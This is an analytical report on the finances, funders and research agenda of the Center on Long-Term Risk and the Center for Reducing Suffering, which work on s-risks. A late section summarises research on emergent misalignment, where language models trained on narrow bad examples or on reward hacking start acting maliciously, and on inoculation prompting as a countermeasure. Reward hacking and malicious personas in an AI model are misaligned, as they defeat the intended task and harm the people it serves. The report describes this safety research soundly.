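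The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent £0.86 million on employees in 2024, after budgeting £1.26 million in its median scenario and £1.70 million in its full budget. A lack of donations does not explain why it spent less than the median plan, because its income was close to the median forecast of £2.36 million.

These unrealized plans also made CLR's money seem likely to run out sooner. At the end of 2023, it had about £1.9 million in cash after subtracting its debts and the money reserved for grants. That would have lasted 13 months at its 2023 rate of spending, but only eight at the rate in its full budget for 2024.

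As of April 2026, the Charity Commission's register did not yet list 2025 accounts for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which has filed each year's accounts at the end of the following October. In its *2025 Budget*, CLR planned for £1.97 million in income and £1.50 million in spending. It budgeted £138,240 for rent, less than a quarter of what it had paid for rent and maintenance in 2024, and £153,031 for compute and paid online workers, which it uses for experiments on AI models.

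The cash CLR held at the end of 2024 would have lasted more than 17 months on that budget. Its runway had almost tripled in two years, even though its income had fallen.

### Money from related parties

CLR's accounts also report how much it received from related parties:

| Period | Total donations and grants | From related parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3,375,025 | £2,731,439 | 81% |
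| 2023 | £3,031,864 | £1,631,234 | 54% |
| 2024 | £2,266,144 | £471,584 | 21% |

The amount from everyone else rose from about £0.64 million to £1.79 million. CLR may have found new supporters, but the related parties' share could also have fallen in several ways without any new donors. CLR does not name its related parties, so its accounts do not show whether the two groups stayed the same. If they did, the rise would be strong evidence of new supporters.

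EAF was probably one of the related parties. In the first accounts, CLR disclosed EAF's gift of equipment as coming from a related party, so it presumably counted cash from EAF the same way. But EAF often passed on other people's money. Its US affiliate received Tallinn's 2021 grant of $1,218,000 on CLR's behalf, and Tallinn was not an insider at CLR.

At $1.30 to the pound, that grant was worth about £937,000. If EAF passed all of it on during the first period, and CLR counted it as related-party money, the insiders' own share was about 53 percent instead of 81 percent. If the remaining related-party money also came from a single funder, such as Polaris, CLR had 2.8 effective funders in that period, compared with 1.5 when all the related-party money is treated as one source. Tracing the money to its origin would therefore make CLR look less dependent, although it usually makes a charity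 look more so.

Changes on the board could also have lowered the share. The three trustees who joined when CLR registered in July 2021 were Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. All three have worked for Polaris, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Kestenholz left the board that September, and Donnelly resigned as chair on July 3, 2023. If Polaris was a related party only because of Donnelly, a grant from Polaris in June 2023 would have counted toward the total, but one in August might not have.

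Polaris may still have been a related party after that point. Vollmer remained a trustee, and Stefan Torges, who also worked for Polaris at some stage, joined the board as Donnelly left. But working for a funder does not mean controlling it, so these ties would not necessarily have made Polaris a related party.

In its 2024 figures, CLR may have stopped counting EAF as a related party too. CLR reports that EAF transferred both restricted and unrestricted donations to it around the time of EAF's liquidation. CLR's restricted income in 2024 was £136,949, but it reported only £9,002 of it as coming from related parties. Either EAF transferred very little restricted money or CLR no longer classed EAF as related.

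Macroscopic was still funding CLR in 2024, but its share is uncertain. It gave at most 21 percent of the donations if CLR counted it as a related party, but could have given most of the other 79 percent if CLR did not. Assuming the related-party money came from one funder, CLR had 1.5 effective funders if a single other funder gave the rest, or 23 if thousands of small donors did.

CLR's other known funders make the lower end more plausible. SFF recommended no grant to CLR in 2024, and Open Philanthropy's last published grant for CLR's research dates from 2019. CLR received £2.09 million in grants, of which at most £471,584 can have come from related parties. Among the institutions that CLR names, the main possible sources of the remaining sum, at least £1.62 million, are Macroscopic, Community Foundation Ireland and EAF, unless part of an earlier SFF grant arrived late.

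Direct gifts from individuals were a very small part of CLR's income. They came to £18,774 in the first period and £8,904 in 2023, then rose to £172,252 in 2024. In the first two periods, CLR also received Gift Aid, a 25 percent government supplement on British taxpayers' donations, worth almost exactly a quarter of the direct gifts, so nearly all the direct donors seem to have been British taxpayers. Donors in other countries had good reason to give through EAF, which could offer them tax deductions, and CLR would have recorded their money as a grant. The increase in 2024 may therefore mean that some donors switched to giving directly as EAF closed.

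The Charity Commission's *Financial history* records no income for CLR from government grants or contracts in any of the three periods. In each annual report, CLR's trustees list the loss of funding as a key risk and say they guard against it by monitoring the diversity of its funding and keeping substantial reserves. The growth of the reserves is much easier to verify than any growth in the number of funders.

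### EAF's liquidation and the CLR Fund

EAF's Swiss foundation decided to cease operations in 2024 and entered liquidation that December. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives 2025 as the year the foundation stopped operating. CLR does not report separately how much it received from the closure. Any final transfer would have been a one-time addition to CLR's 2024 income, so its regular income may have fallen by more than 24 percent.

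The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) needed another way to offer donors tax relief. Most gifts now go through Giving What We Can, an organization that encourages people to donate a share of their income. According to CLR's *Donate*, this allows donors in Britain, the US and the Netherlands to get tax relief. Donors in Germany and Switzerland can get it only if they give more than €20,000 through a different intermediary, Effektiv Spenden. Small donors in those two countries, where CLR began, therefore get no tax relief.

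The new arrangement may also make CLR's funding look more independent in future accounts. Giving What We Can is presumably not a related party, so if a donor who used to give through EAF gives the same amount through Giving What We Can, the gift could move from the related-party total to the rest of CLR's income.

EAF had been important to the CLR Fund as well, since it paid many of the grants that the fund's managers recommended:

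| Period | Grants paid by CLR | Grants paid by EAF |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | None | Nine, totaling $304,350 |
| 2023 | Three, totaling £31,533 | Four, totaling £63,900 |
| 2024 | Three, totaling £128,874 | Four, totaling £9,724 |

The fund's grants, including those paid by EAF, rose from about £95,000 to £139,000 in 2024. Grantmaking seems to have quadrupled if only CLR's own payments are counted. The 2024 total was still less than the roughly £234,000 granted in the first period, converted at $1.30 to the pound.

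The recipients included an academic who wanted to spend less time teaching and more on cooperative AI, and an independent researcher who needed travel money to work with others in London. Another grant paid the tuition and living expenses of a former summer fellow completing a master's degree. Small grants like these can let people stay in the field without a salaried position in it.

The fund had difficulty attracting donations after the shortfall. CLR's 2023 budget included £160,000 in restricted donations for the fund, but only £40,790 arrived. Most CLR supporters evidently preferred to pay for its own staff, or at least to let CLR decide how to use their money. CLR's board appoints the committee that evaluates the grants, and two trustees sit on it, so outside researchers who apply to the fund still rely on people close to CLR.

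### The appeal for 2026

In December 2025 CLR asked donors for $400,000, less than a fifth of its main goal three years earlier. It planned to hire one to three researchers for experiments on AI models, one for conceptual work on when to act against s-risks, and a community coordinator (Cook, 2025, *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*). The money would also pay for computing and help CLR keep twelve months of reserves.

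This appeal for growth followed a year of departures. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January. Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook took over the leadership, but Taylor left in August, while Cook stayed on as managing director. CLR gave community building a lower priority and took four summer fellows, down from ten in each of the previous two years, though Cook said CLR had chosen a smaller group so that it could supervise each fellow better.

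The request is somewhat surprising given CLR's finances a year earlier. If the 2025 budget had gone as planned, CLR would have ended the year with about £2.7 million in available cash, enough for twelve months of spending even if its budget grew by almost 80 percent. CLR therefore probably either raised less than it had hoped in 2025 or planned a much larger budget for 2026. SFF's recommendation of only $200,000 in 2025 is consistent with the first explanation.

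The result of the appeal does not appear on CLR's transparency page, which CLR updated in October 2026, or in the comments on the EA Forum. SFF recommended $362,000 for CLR in its 2026 round, nearly the amount CLR had asked for. But SFF did not expect to announce results before September, which would have been too late to pay for hiring early in the year.

CLR's grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for research on whether training an AI model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in other settings. The foundation got most of its own 2024 income from Macroscopic. CLR's staff advised on the foundation's creation and helped with its administration.

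This indirect dependence is small, and CLR's direct funding matters far more. Even if all £74,344 had arrived in 2025, it would have been less than 4 percent of CLR's planned income. If Macroscopic directly provided 40 percent of that income, adding the foundation's grant would raise Macroscopic's share to just under 44 percent.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), the field's other active organization, is much smaller than CLR. Its yearly budget has usually been around $125,000, less than the £115,000 CLR set aside for repairs to its old office. At the exchange rate CRS uses, CLR accounted for about 96 percent of the two groups' combined spending in 2024, so even a large change in CRS's funding would barely affect how concentrated the field's money is.

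The Center for Reducing Suffering grew from three people to seven in 2025. That November, it expected to need at least $200,000 for the following year. It had $75,000 in reserve, enough for about seven months at its old budget but less than five at the new one. It estimated that it needed at least another $150,000 to fund itself for twelve months.

A reader on the EA Forum asked how a budget of $200,000 could support seven people, when some organizations would spend that much on one. Tobias Baumann, a co-founder, answered that several of them worked part-time, making about five full-time positions, and that salaries were moderate. Baumann also did not need a regular salary. The budget comes to about $40,000 per full-time position, including all other costs. CLR spent about £81,000 per employee in 2024, excluding office costs.

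Baumann's unpaid work is effectively a donation, although it does not appear in the budget. Volunteers also did the work in the early years of the Foundational Research Institute. This arrangement allows CRS to survive on little money, but it also makes the group dependent on Baumann in a way that would not appear in a list of donors. If Baumann needed a salary or left, CRS would have to raise more money to do the same amount of work.

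At the end of 2025, the Center for Reducing Suffering appealed for $200,000. The first $100,000 would let it keep its key people, and the full amount would pay for the equivalent of three full-time employees and an expanded fellowship. The remaining two full-time positions would presumably depend on its reserves, other income, or people who, like Baumann, do not need to be paid.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) says that a diverse group of individuals funds it and promises that donations do not influence its aims, but it does not publish how much its largest donors give. One person giving $100,000 would supply 80 percent of its budget, and CRS would then have fewer than 1.6 effective funders, however many other people contributed. Its funding may be less concentrated than CLR's, but the fact that all its donors are individuals does not establish this.

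## How far funders shaped the size and agenda of the field

In September 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on reducing s-risks. There seems to be no newer count, but staff numbers at the two active organizations allow a rough estimate. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has the equivalent of about five full-time employees. CLR averaged 17 in 2024 but then lost people, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put its staff at five that September. The two organizations together therefore have about 10 to 22 people. Independent researchers would add a few more, and including cooperative AI would add the eight people in Vincent Conitzer's research group.

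The same analysis estimated that 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety, compared with 400 in the 2022 estimate. About 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. CLR and CRS would make up 1 to 2 percent of the 1,100. The figures are approximate because the author found organizations partly with an AI search tool and judged their size from their websites. One commenter objected that the method misses researchers whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organizations. If so, the true share for s-risks is smaller. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI.

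The gap in money is wider. The table uses estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026. The figure for s-risk research is CLR's 2025 budget, converted into dollars, plus CRS's usual budget. The 2026 figure assumes that CLR kept its budget and, on top of that, spent the full $400,000 it had asked donors for.

| | 2025 (millions of dollars) | Expected in 2026 (millions of dollars) |
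|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| All AI safety funders listed | 566 | 1,852 |
| CLR and CRS | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Spending on s-risk research thus equaled about 0.4 percent of what AI safety funders gave in 2025, and perhaps 0.14 percent in 2026. The totals count some money twice, and the 2026 figures for Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic include work outside AI safety. But the table leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research. Even if all of Macroscopic's 2025 giving counted as s-risk funding, the field's share would be under 6 percent.

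### Too few willing funders

Money does not seem to have been the main limit on the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2023 and 2024. A shortfall forced CLR to cut its budget in the winter of 2022, but its income recovered in 2023. It still spent less on staff in 2024 than the year before, and far less than it had planned, although donations came in about as forecast. When the trustees signed the 2024 accounts in October 2025, CLR had more than 12 months of reserves, including money that other organizations held for it.

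CRS was short of money in late 2025, when it told donors that it needed $100,000 just to keep its key people.

A lack of funders could also have kept people out of the field, which would not appear in any organization's accounts. Macroscopic, whose smallest grants are about $100,000 according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, does not respond to most proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many smaller grants, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Someone who wanted $30,000 for an independent s-risk project had few places to ask besides the CLR Fund. Only six of the 13 funders in the *Bulletin* take general applications, and they account for about 8 percent of the money expected in 2026. Some of the others run calls on particular topics, but a newcomer outside their networks would have trouble getting their attention.

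The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists only three of the 13 funders among its institutional donors: Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving and SFF. The other ten may have been unwilling to fund it, but some of them are new and CLR's list may be incomplete. At least two of CLR's past funders were willing to support similar organizations on a much larger scale. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and SFF among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. FAR.AI's funding commitments for 2025 were about ten times CLR's spending in 2024.

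A field can grow with few funders. AI safety nearly tripled its staff between 2022 and 2025, even though Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the 2025 money in the table. The Herfindahl index for AI safety as a whole that year was 0.54, equivalent to 1.8 funders of equal size. By the same measure, CLR had between 1.5 and 2.8 funders in its first accounting period, depending on how one traces the money. AI safety's dominant funder wanted the field to grow, while s-risk research had no funder of that size that wanted the same for it.

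### Disagreement about the arguments

If instead most people don't find the case convincing, well-informed donors with plenty of money would decline to give, or would give a little and put much more elsewhere. Advisers without a grant to make would also rank the cause low.

80,000 Hours focuses on extinction partly because it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely. It reasons that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, so strong incentives may prevent the worst futures. It also takes seriously the opposing arguments that slavery and factory farming are precedents for suffering on a huge scale, and that better technology lets a cruel or indifferent actor do more harm. Its website's 2026 menu lists s-risks under "emerging priorities", separate from "core problems" such as loss of control over AI.

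Large donors have acted as if they agreed. Open Philanthropy's staff talked with CLR's researchers for years after the 2019 grant, but no later grant for this research is on record. CLR's share of SFF's budget shrank as that budget grew.

A donor could also accept the premises about s-risks and still hesitate to fund the research, if they thought some of it was unpromising. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a testimonial for CLR's 2023 appeal that he was glad someone was doing CLR's job, but that he would endorse CLR more fully if it spent less effort on what seemed to him "obvious dead-ends".

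80,000 Hours says that so few people study s-risks that it is hard to know how likely they are. More research might raise or lower its estimate, but a low estimate discourages people from funding that research.

The main evidence on the other side is interest from young researchers. CLR's online introductory fellowship had 23 participants in early 2024, and its 2025 summer fellowship attracted a record number of applications. Some applicants may have wanted any position in AI safety, so these numbers are weak evidence that they accepted the case for s-risks. But more people were willing to try the work than CLR could supervise.

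### Researchers and managers

CLR had unspent money, delayed projects and programs that stopped when one person left, as would be expected if suitable staff were scarce.

In its review of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said that limited staff capacity had prevented it from organizing more events and resources for people interested in s-risks. One departure that summer had delayed improvements to its IT, security and management of visas and risks. Staff capacity was limited again in 2024. CLR reported that three of the four people who served in senior management that year had left the management team by the end of January 2025. Community building shrank in late 2024 because of the changes in leadership and strategy and because temporary contracts ended.

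In 2025, after further staff departures, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave community building a lower priority and put off hiring a community coordinator until 2026. It was holding about a year's reserves, so it could have afforded the hire. Probably nobody had time to recruit and manage a coordinator, or the new leaders wanted to settle their strategy first.

CLR also had trouble keeping the people it trained. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had received one of the EAF Fund's first grants and later became a lead researcher at CLR, left for OpenAI in 2022. He had been happy at CLR but was mostly forecasting AI progress, which was easier to do from inside an AI lab. Former summer fellows went to Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and other groups. CLR counted these moves as a benefit to longtermism, which they may have been, but they did not enlarge the s-risk field.

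The explanations based on money and staff partly overlap. A researcher who has just taken a pay cut has more reason to take a job elsewhere, and a charity that expects another shortfall will hesitate to offer permanent contracts. Some of the turnover in 2024 and 2025 could be a delayed effect of the 2022 crisis. But CLR chose only four summer fellows from its record pool of applicants so it could supervise them well, which suggests that experienced mentors were scarcer than money by then.

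### Caution about outreach

Of the four explanations, CLR's own caution is the easiest to document, because CLR described it openly. In 2022 it wrote that it was careful in how it communicated about s-risks, which limited its outreach tools. That year it had individual contact with more than 150 people who might contribute, and it thought five to ten of them could become really valuable members of the community. Without some kind of mass outreach among effective altruists, it expected growth to stay at its "current low rate".

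CLR left much of its research unpublished because it thought drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. This probably narrowed its choice of funders. CLR admitted that it could not give a coherent public account of its progress, so donors who did not know the staff had little to judge it by, while a former colleague at Polaris could supply the missing information.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a partial test of whether more public outreach brings in funding. It says it gives away books, runs an introductory fellowship and a newsletter, and plans to try video. It grew from three people to seven in 2025, but its budget was still a small fraction of CLR's, so outreach alone does not bring in much money. The comparison is imperfect because CRS does more work on suffering-focused ethics, which appeals to fewer AI safety donors than research on AI conflict does.

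Disagreement with the case for s-risks probably explains most of the difference in size between this field and AI safety, because it explains both the small number of funders and the small grants from funders who knew the work. It doesn't explain why CLR spent less on staff in 2024 despite having more than £2 million in the bank. The shortage of managers and experienced researchers explains that better. Caution made both problems somewhat worse. Even if a new funder had offered CLR $10 million in 2025, CLR would have had room for perhaps five more employees.

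### How the topics changed

CLR's research has shifted several times since it was the Foundational Research Institute. The dates in the table are approximate because old topics continued alongside new ones.

| Period | Main new topics | Funding at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | How astronomical suffering could come about | Volunteers, then private donors |
| 2016 to 2019 | Bargaining between AI systems and designs that fail safely | A very small number of private donors |
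| 2019 to 2022 | Conflict between AI systems and cooperative AI | Open Philanthropy's grant in 2019; Polaris's commitment to cooperative AI and Tallinn's first grant in 2021 |
| 2022 to 2024 | Evaluation of language models | The shortfall in late 2022; Tallinn's second grant in 2023 |
| 2025 | AI personas, safe Pareto improvements and when to intervene | Small grants for one project; $200,000 from Tallinn |

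Much of the theoretical work aims to make failed negotiations less harmful. One early proposal was to give an AI system a surrogate goal, a decoy it would protect as seriously as its real goals. Anyone trying to extort the system could then threaten the decoy instead, and carrying out the threat would cause little suffering.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an arrangement that changes how parties bargain and leaves none of them worse off. Suppose two AI systems have a 10 percent chance of failing to agree, and failure means a war in which each loses 100 units. Each has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10. If they commit beforehand to replace the war with a contest in which each has the same chance of winning but loses only 10 units, the expected loss falls to 0.10 × 10 = 1. Neither has to concede anything in the negotiation.

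The calculation works only if both sides bargain as they would with a real war at stake. If the lower stakes made them so reckless that they never agreed, the expected loss would be 10 again. CLR spent part of 2025 studying when AI systems would fail to adopt such arrangements by themselves, and when promoting them might backfire. It has begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies.

The work on personas is experimental. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) collaborated on the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can start behaving maliciously in unrelated situations. CLR also contributed to a paper showing that the effect can arise from examples of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task. A further case study found the effect even when the training examples contained no misaligned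 behavior. CLR considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks, presumably because a system with harmful goals could produce far more suffering than an indifferent one.

CLR also led work on inoculation prompting, which means explicitly asking for an unwanted behavior during training so that the model learns to follow an instruction instead of adopting the behavior as part of its general character. Anthropic found that this prevented the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

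### Whether the topics followed the money

Institutional funders did not start the work on AI conflict. EAF listed decision theory and bargaining among its fund's priorities when it opened the fund in November 2018, eight months before Open Philanthropy's grant and before the funder now called Macroscopic existed. EAF's large private donors might have encouraged work on the subject earlier, but nobody outside EAF knows who they were.

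CLR's researchers were interested in cooperation between AI systems before they advised the funder later called Polaris, which committed $15 million to a foundation for cooperative AI in 2021. The money allowed many more people outside CLR to work on the subject, but it followed an agenda that CLR had helped write.

Funders' role in the turn to language models is less clear. CLR began evaluating these models in 2022, before FTX failed, so it did not start this work to replace lost money. It argued that anyone hoping to influence advanced AI should gain experience with existing systems. Many AI safety researchers were drawing the same conclusion as the models improved. Funders were probably responding to the same technical progress while also influencing CLR, and the dates don't show how much each contributed to the change.

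For 2025, the trustees' report in the Center on Long-Term Risk's accounts describes two options for research on language models, of which CLR expected to choose one: personas, or using AI to automate conceptual research. It chose personas, and follow-up work by OpenAI and Anthropic gave it a good scientific reason to continue. Staff changes are another plausible cause, because replacing two or three people in an organization this small can change the agenda without any funder asking for it. Jesse Clifton, who had led the work on conflict, stepped down in January, and Niels Warncke was leading the empirical research by the end of the year. CLR also hired Daniel Tan from the summer fellowship to join the empirical team.

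### Conditions, adaptation and a shared circle

Funders can influence research by attaching conditions to their money, but little of CLR's money came with conditions. In 2024, 94 percent of its income was unrestricted, and the rest was for grants to outside researchers. All of Tallinn's grants were for general support. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute did fund a specific project, the research on spiteful AI models. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's award was small, and CLR had been working on how to prevent "conflict-seeking preferences" since 2022.

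Funders' conditions have affected how people talk about their work more than what they research. The guidelines that EAF adopted around the time of Open Philanthropy's grant covered how to communicate about bad futures, not whether to work on bargaining theory or experiments. Similarly, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, SFF withdrew a recommendation in October 2026, three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements. SFF's administrators also say they don't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. A researcher who depends on such grants has a reason to avoid provocative language, even with complete freedom over the research.

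Applicants may also adapt without being asked and propose what they expect funders to like. This is much harder to detect, since a sincere change of mind and a strategic one look the same from outside. One test is whether CLR moved toward its funders' newer interests. Macroscopic took up AI welfare and the misuse of AI by malevolent people. CLR's 2025 research agendas included neither, and it continued with acausal interactions and unpublished work on when to intervene, which few donors would find attractive. Malicious AI personas do somewhat resemble malevolent people, so the two organizations may still have been thinking along similar lines.

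CLR's experimental work may have been an attempt to adapt to funders' interests, but CLR's share of SFF's money did not recover in 2025 or 2026.

The remaining possibility is that funders and researchers agreed because they were largely the same people. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* names the founders of Macroscopic as Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz. At least three of them had worked for EAF or sat on its board. CLR advised the funder on grants while receiving money from it.

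These people have worked together for so long that it makes little sense to ask which of them imposed the agenda on the others. A funder in this position does not need to set conditions, because applicants already know what it wants. CLR also influenced funders, since its advice could direct far more money than CLR received, as the $15 million for cooperative AI illustrates. CLR now describes this advice as past work, but Macroscopic still funds CLR.

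This mechanism fits the dates best of the three. Funders probably had a modest effect on which questions CLR studied and a larger one on which of its ideas became fields with their own laboratories and foundations. Work on malevolence, AI welfare and cooperative AI found a rich sponsor, while the broad theory of s-risks, which CLR and CRS still pursue, mostly did not.

### The case for a few committed funders

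Research on s-risks can take a long time to produce results an outsider would recognize. CLR's researchers were discussing surrogate goals before 2019. They completed formal work on safe Pareto improvements in 2024 and planned to turn it into concrete requests to AI companies in 2026. A donor who understood the theory could see why it might be worth waiting, but one who expected a practical result from a two-year grant would have given up well before then.

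Concentrated funding also saves time on fundraising. CLR attributed £8,353, or 0.4 percent, of its 2024 spending to raising funds, and received £2.27 million in donations and grants. The cost was higher if researchers spent unrecorded hours talking to funders, but it was still very low. By contrast, CRS, which relies on individual donors, has a development and partnerships manager on a team of about five full-time equivalents.

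Expert funders can also spare researchers from having to argue for basic premises. CLR could discuss with Polaris whether a particular project was any good without first convincing it that digital minds might matter or that AI systems might make threats.

The research that Chikoto and colleagues review suggests that a few large gifts can also let an organization grow faster. CLR built a research team and fitted out a London office within about a year, though it was cutting its budget soon afterward.

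### Shocks, blind spots and criticism

More funders would protect CLR from such shocks only if their finances were independent. If each of three funders has a 10 percent chance of stopping its support in a given year, and those risks are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a thousand. If all three depend on the same asset, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

CLR's funders may be closer to the second case. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is tied to AI, and Macroscopic was an early investor in Anthropic. These are CLR's three best-known current sources of money, so a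 crash could hit all of them in the year CLR most needed a replacement.

Another respondent suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI progress stalled. That is plausible for urgent work on current models but less convincing for s-risk theory, which would have more time to mature before anyone needed it. Laying off the few people who understand it would harm the field, since they might not come back. A year's reserves would give CLR time to look for other donors, but hundreds of other AI safety groups would be looking at the same time.

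Shared assumptions could also harm the field, though more slowly. CLR and Macroscopic both give great weight to conflict between AI systems. If the worst risks instead come from, for example, public indifference to digital minds, CRS's work on values might be more important than its budget suggests. CLR accounts for nearly all of the combined spending of CLR and CRS, so a mistake in its priorities would affect nearly the whole field. Macroscopic's support for AI welfare research reduces this risk somewhat.

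Financial interests could also bias funders. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, it and its partner foundation would give a malaria charity all their shares in the AI companies they invest in. It wanted its funding for AI policy to be independent of those companies' profits. Macroscopic makes both grants and investments in AI but has published no comparable policy.

Outside criticism could correct some of these errors, but CLR has received less of it than it would in a larger field. Much of its research is private, and SFF does not explain its grants. CLR does submit papers to journals and conferences and ask outside researchers to comment on drafts, but in 2022 it reported that its main series of posts on AI conflict had received little engagement.

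The experiments on personas have changed this more than any shift in funding has. OpenAI and Anthropic followed up the work on emergent misalignment without having to accept anything about s-risks, so a laboratory with no ties to CLR's donors could find an error in those experiments. CLR's theories about which interventions might backfire get no such test, and most people able to judge them have worked for CLR or one of its funders.
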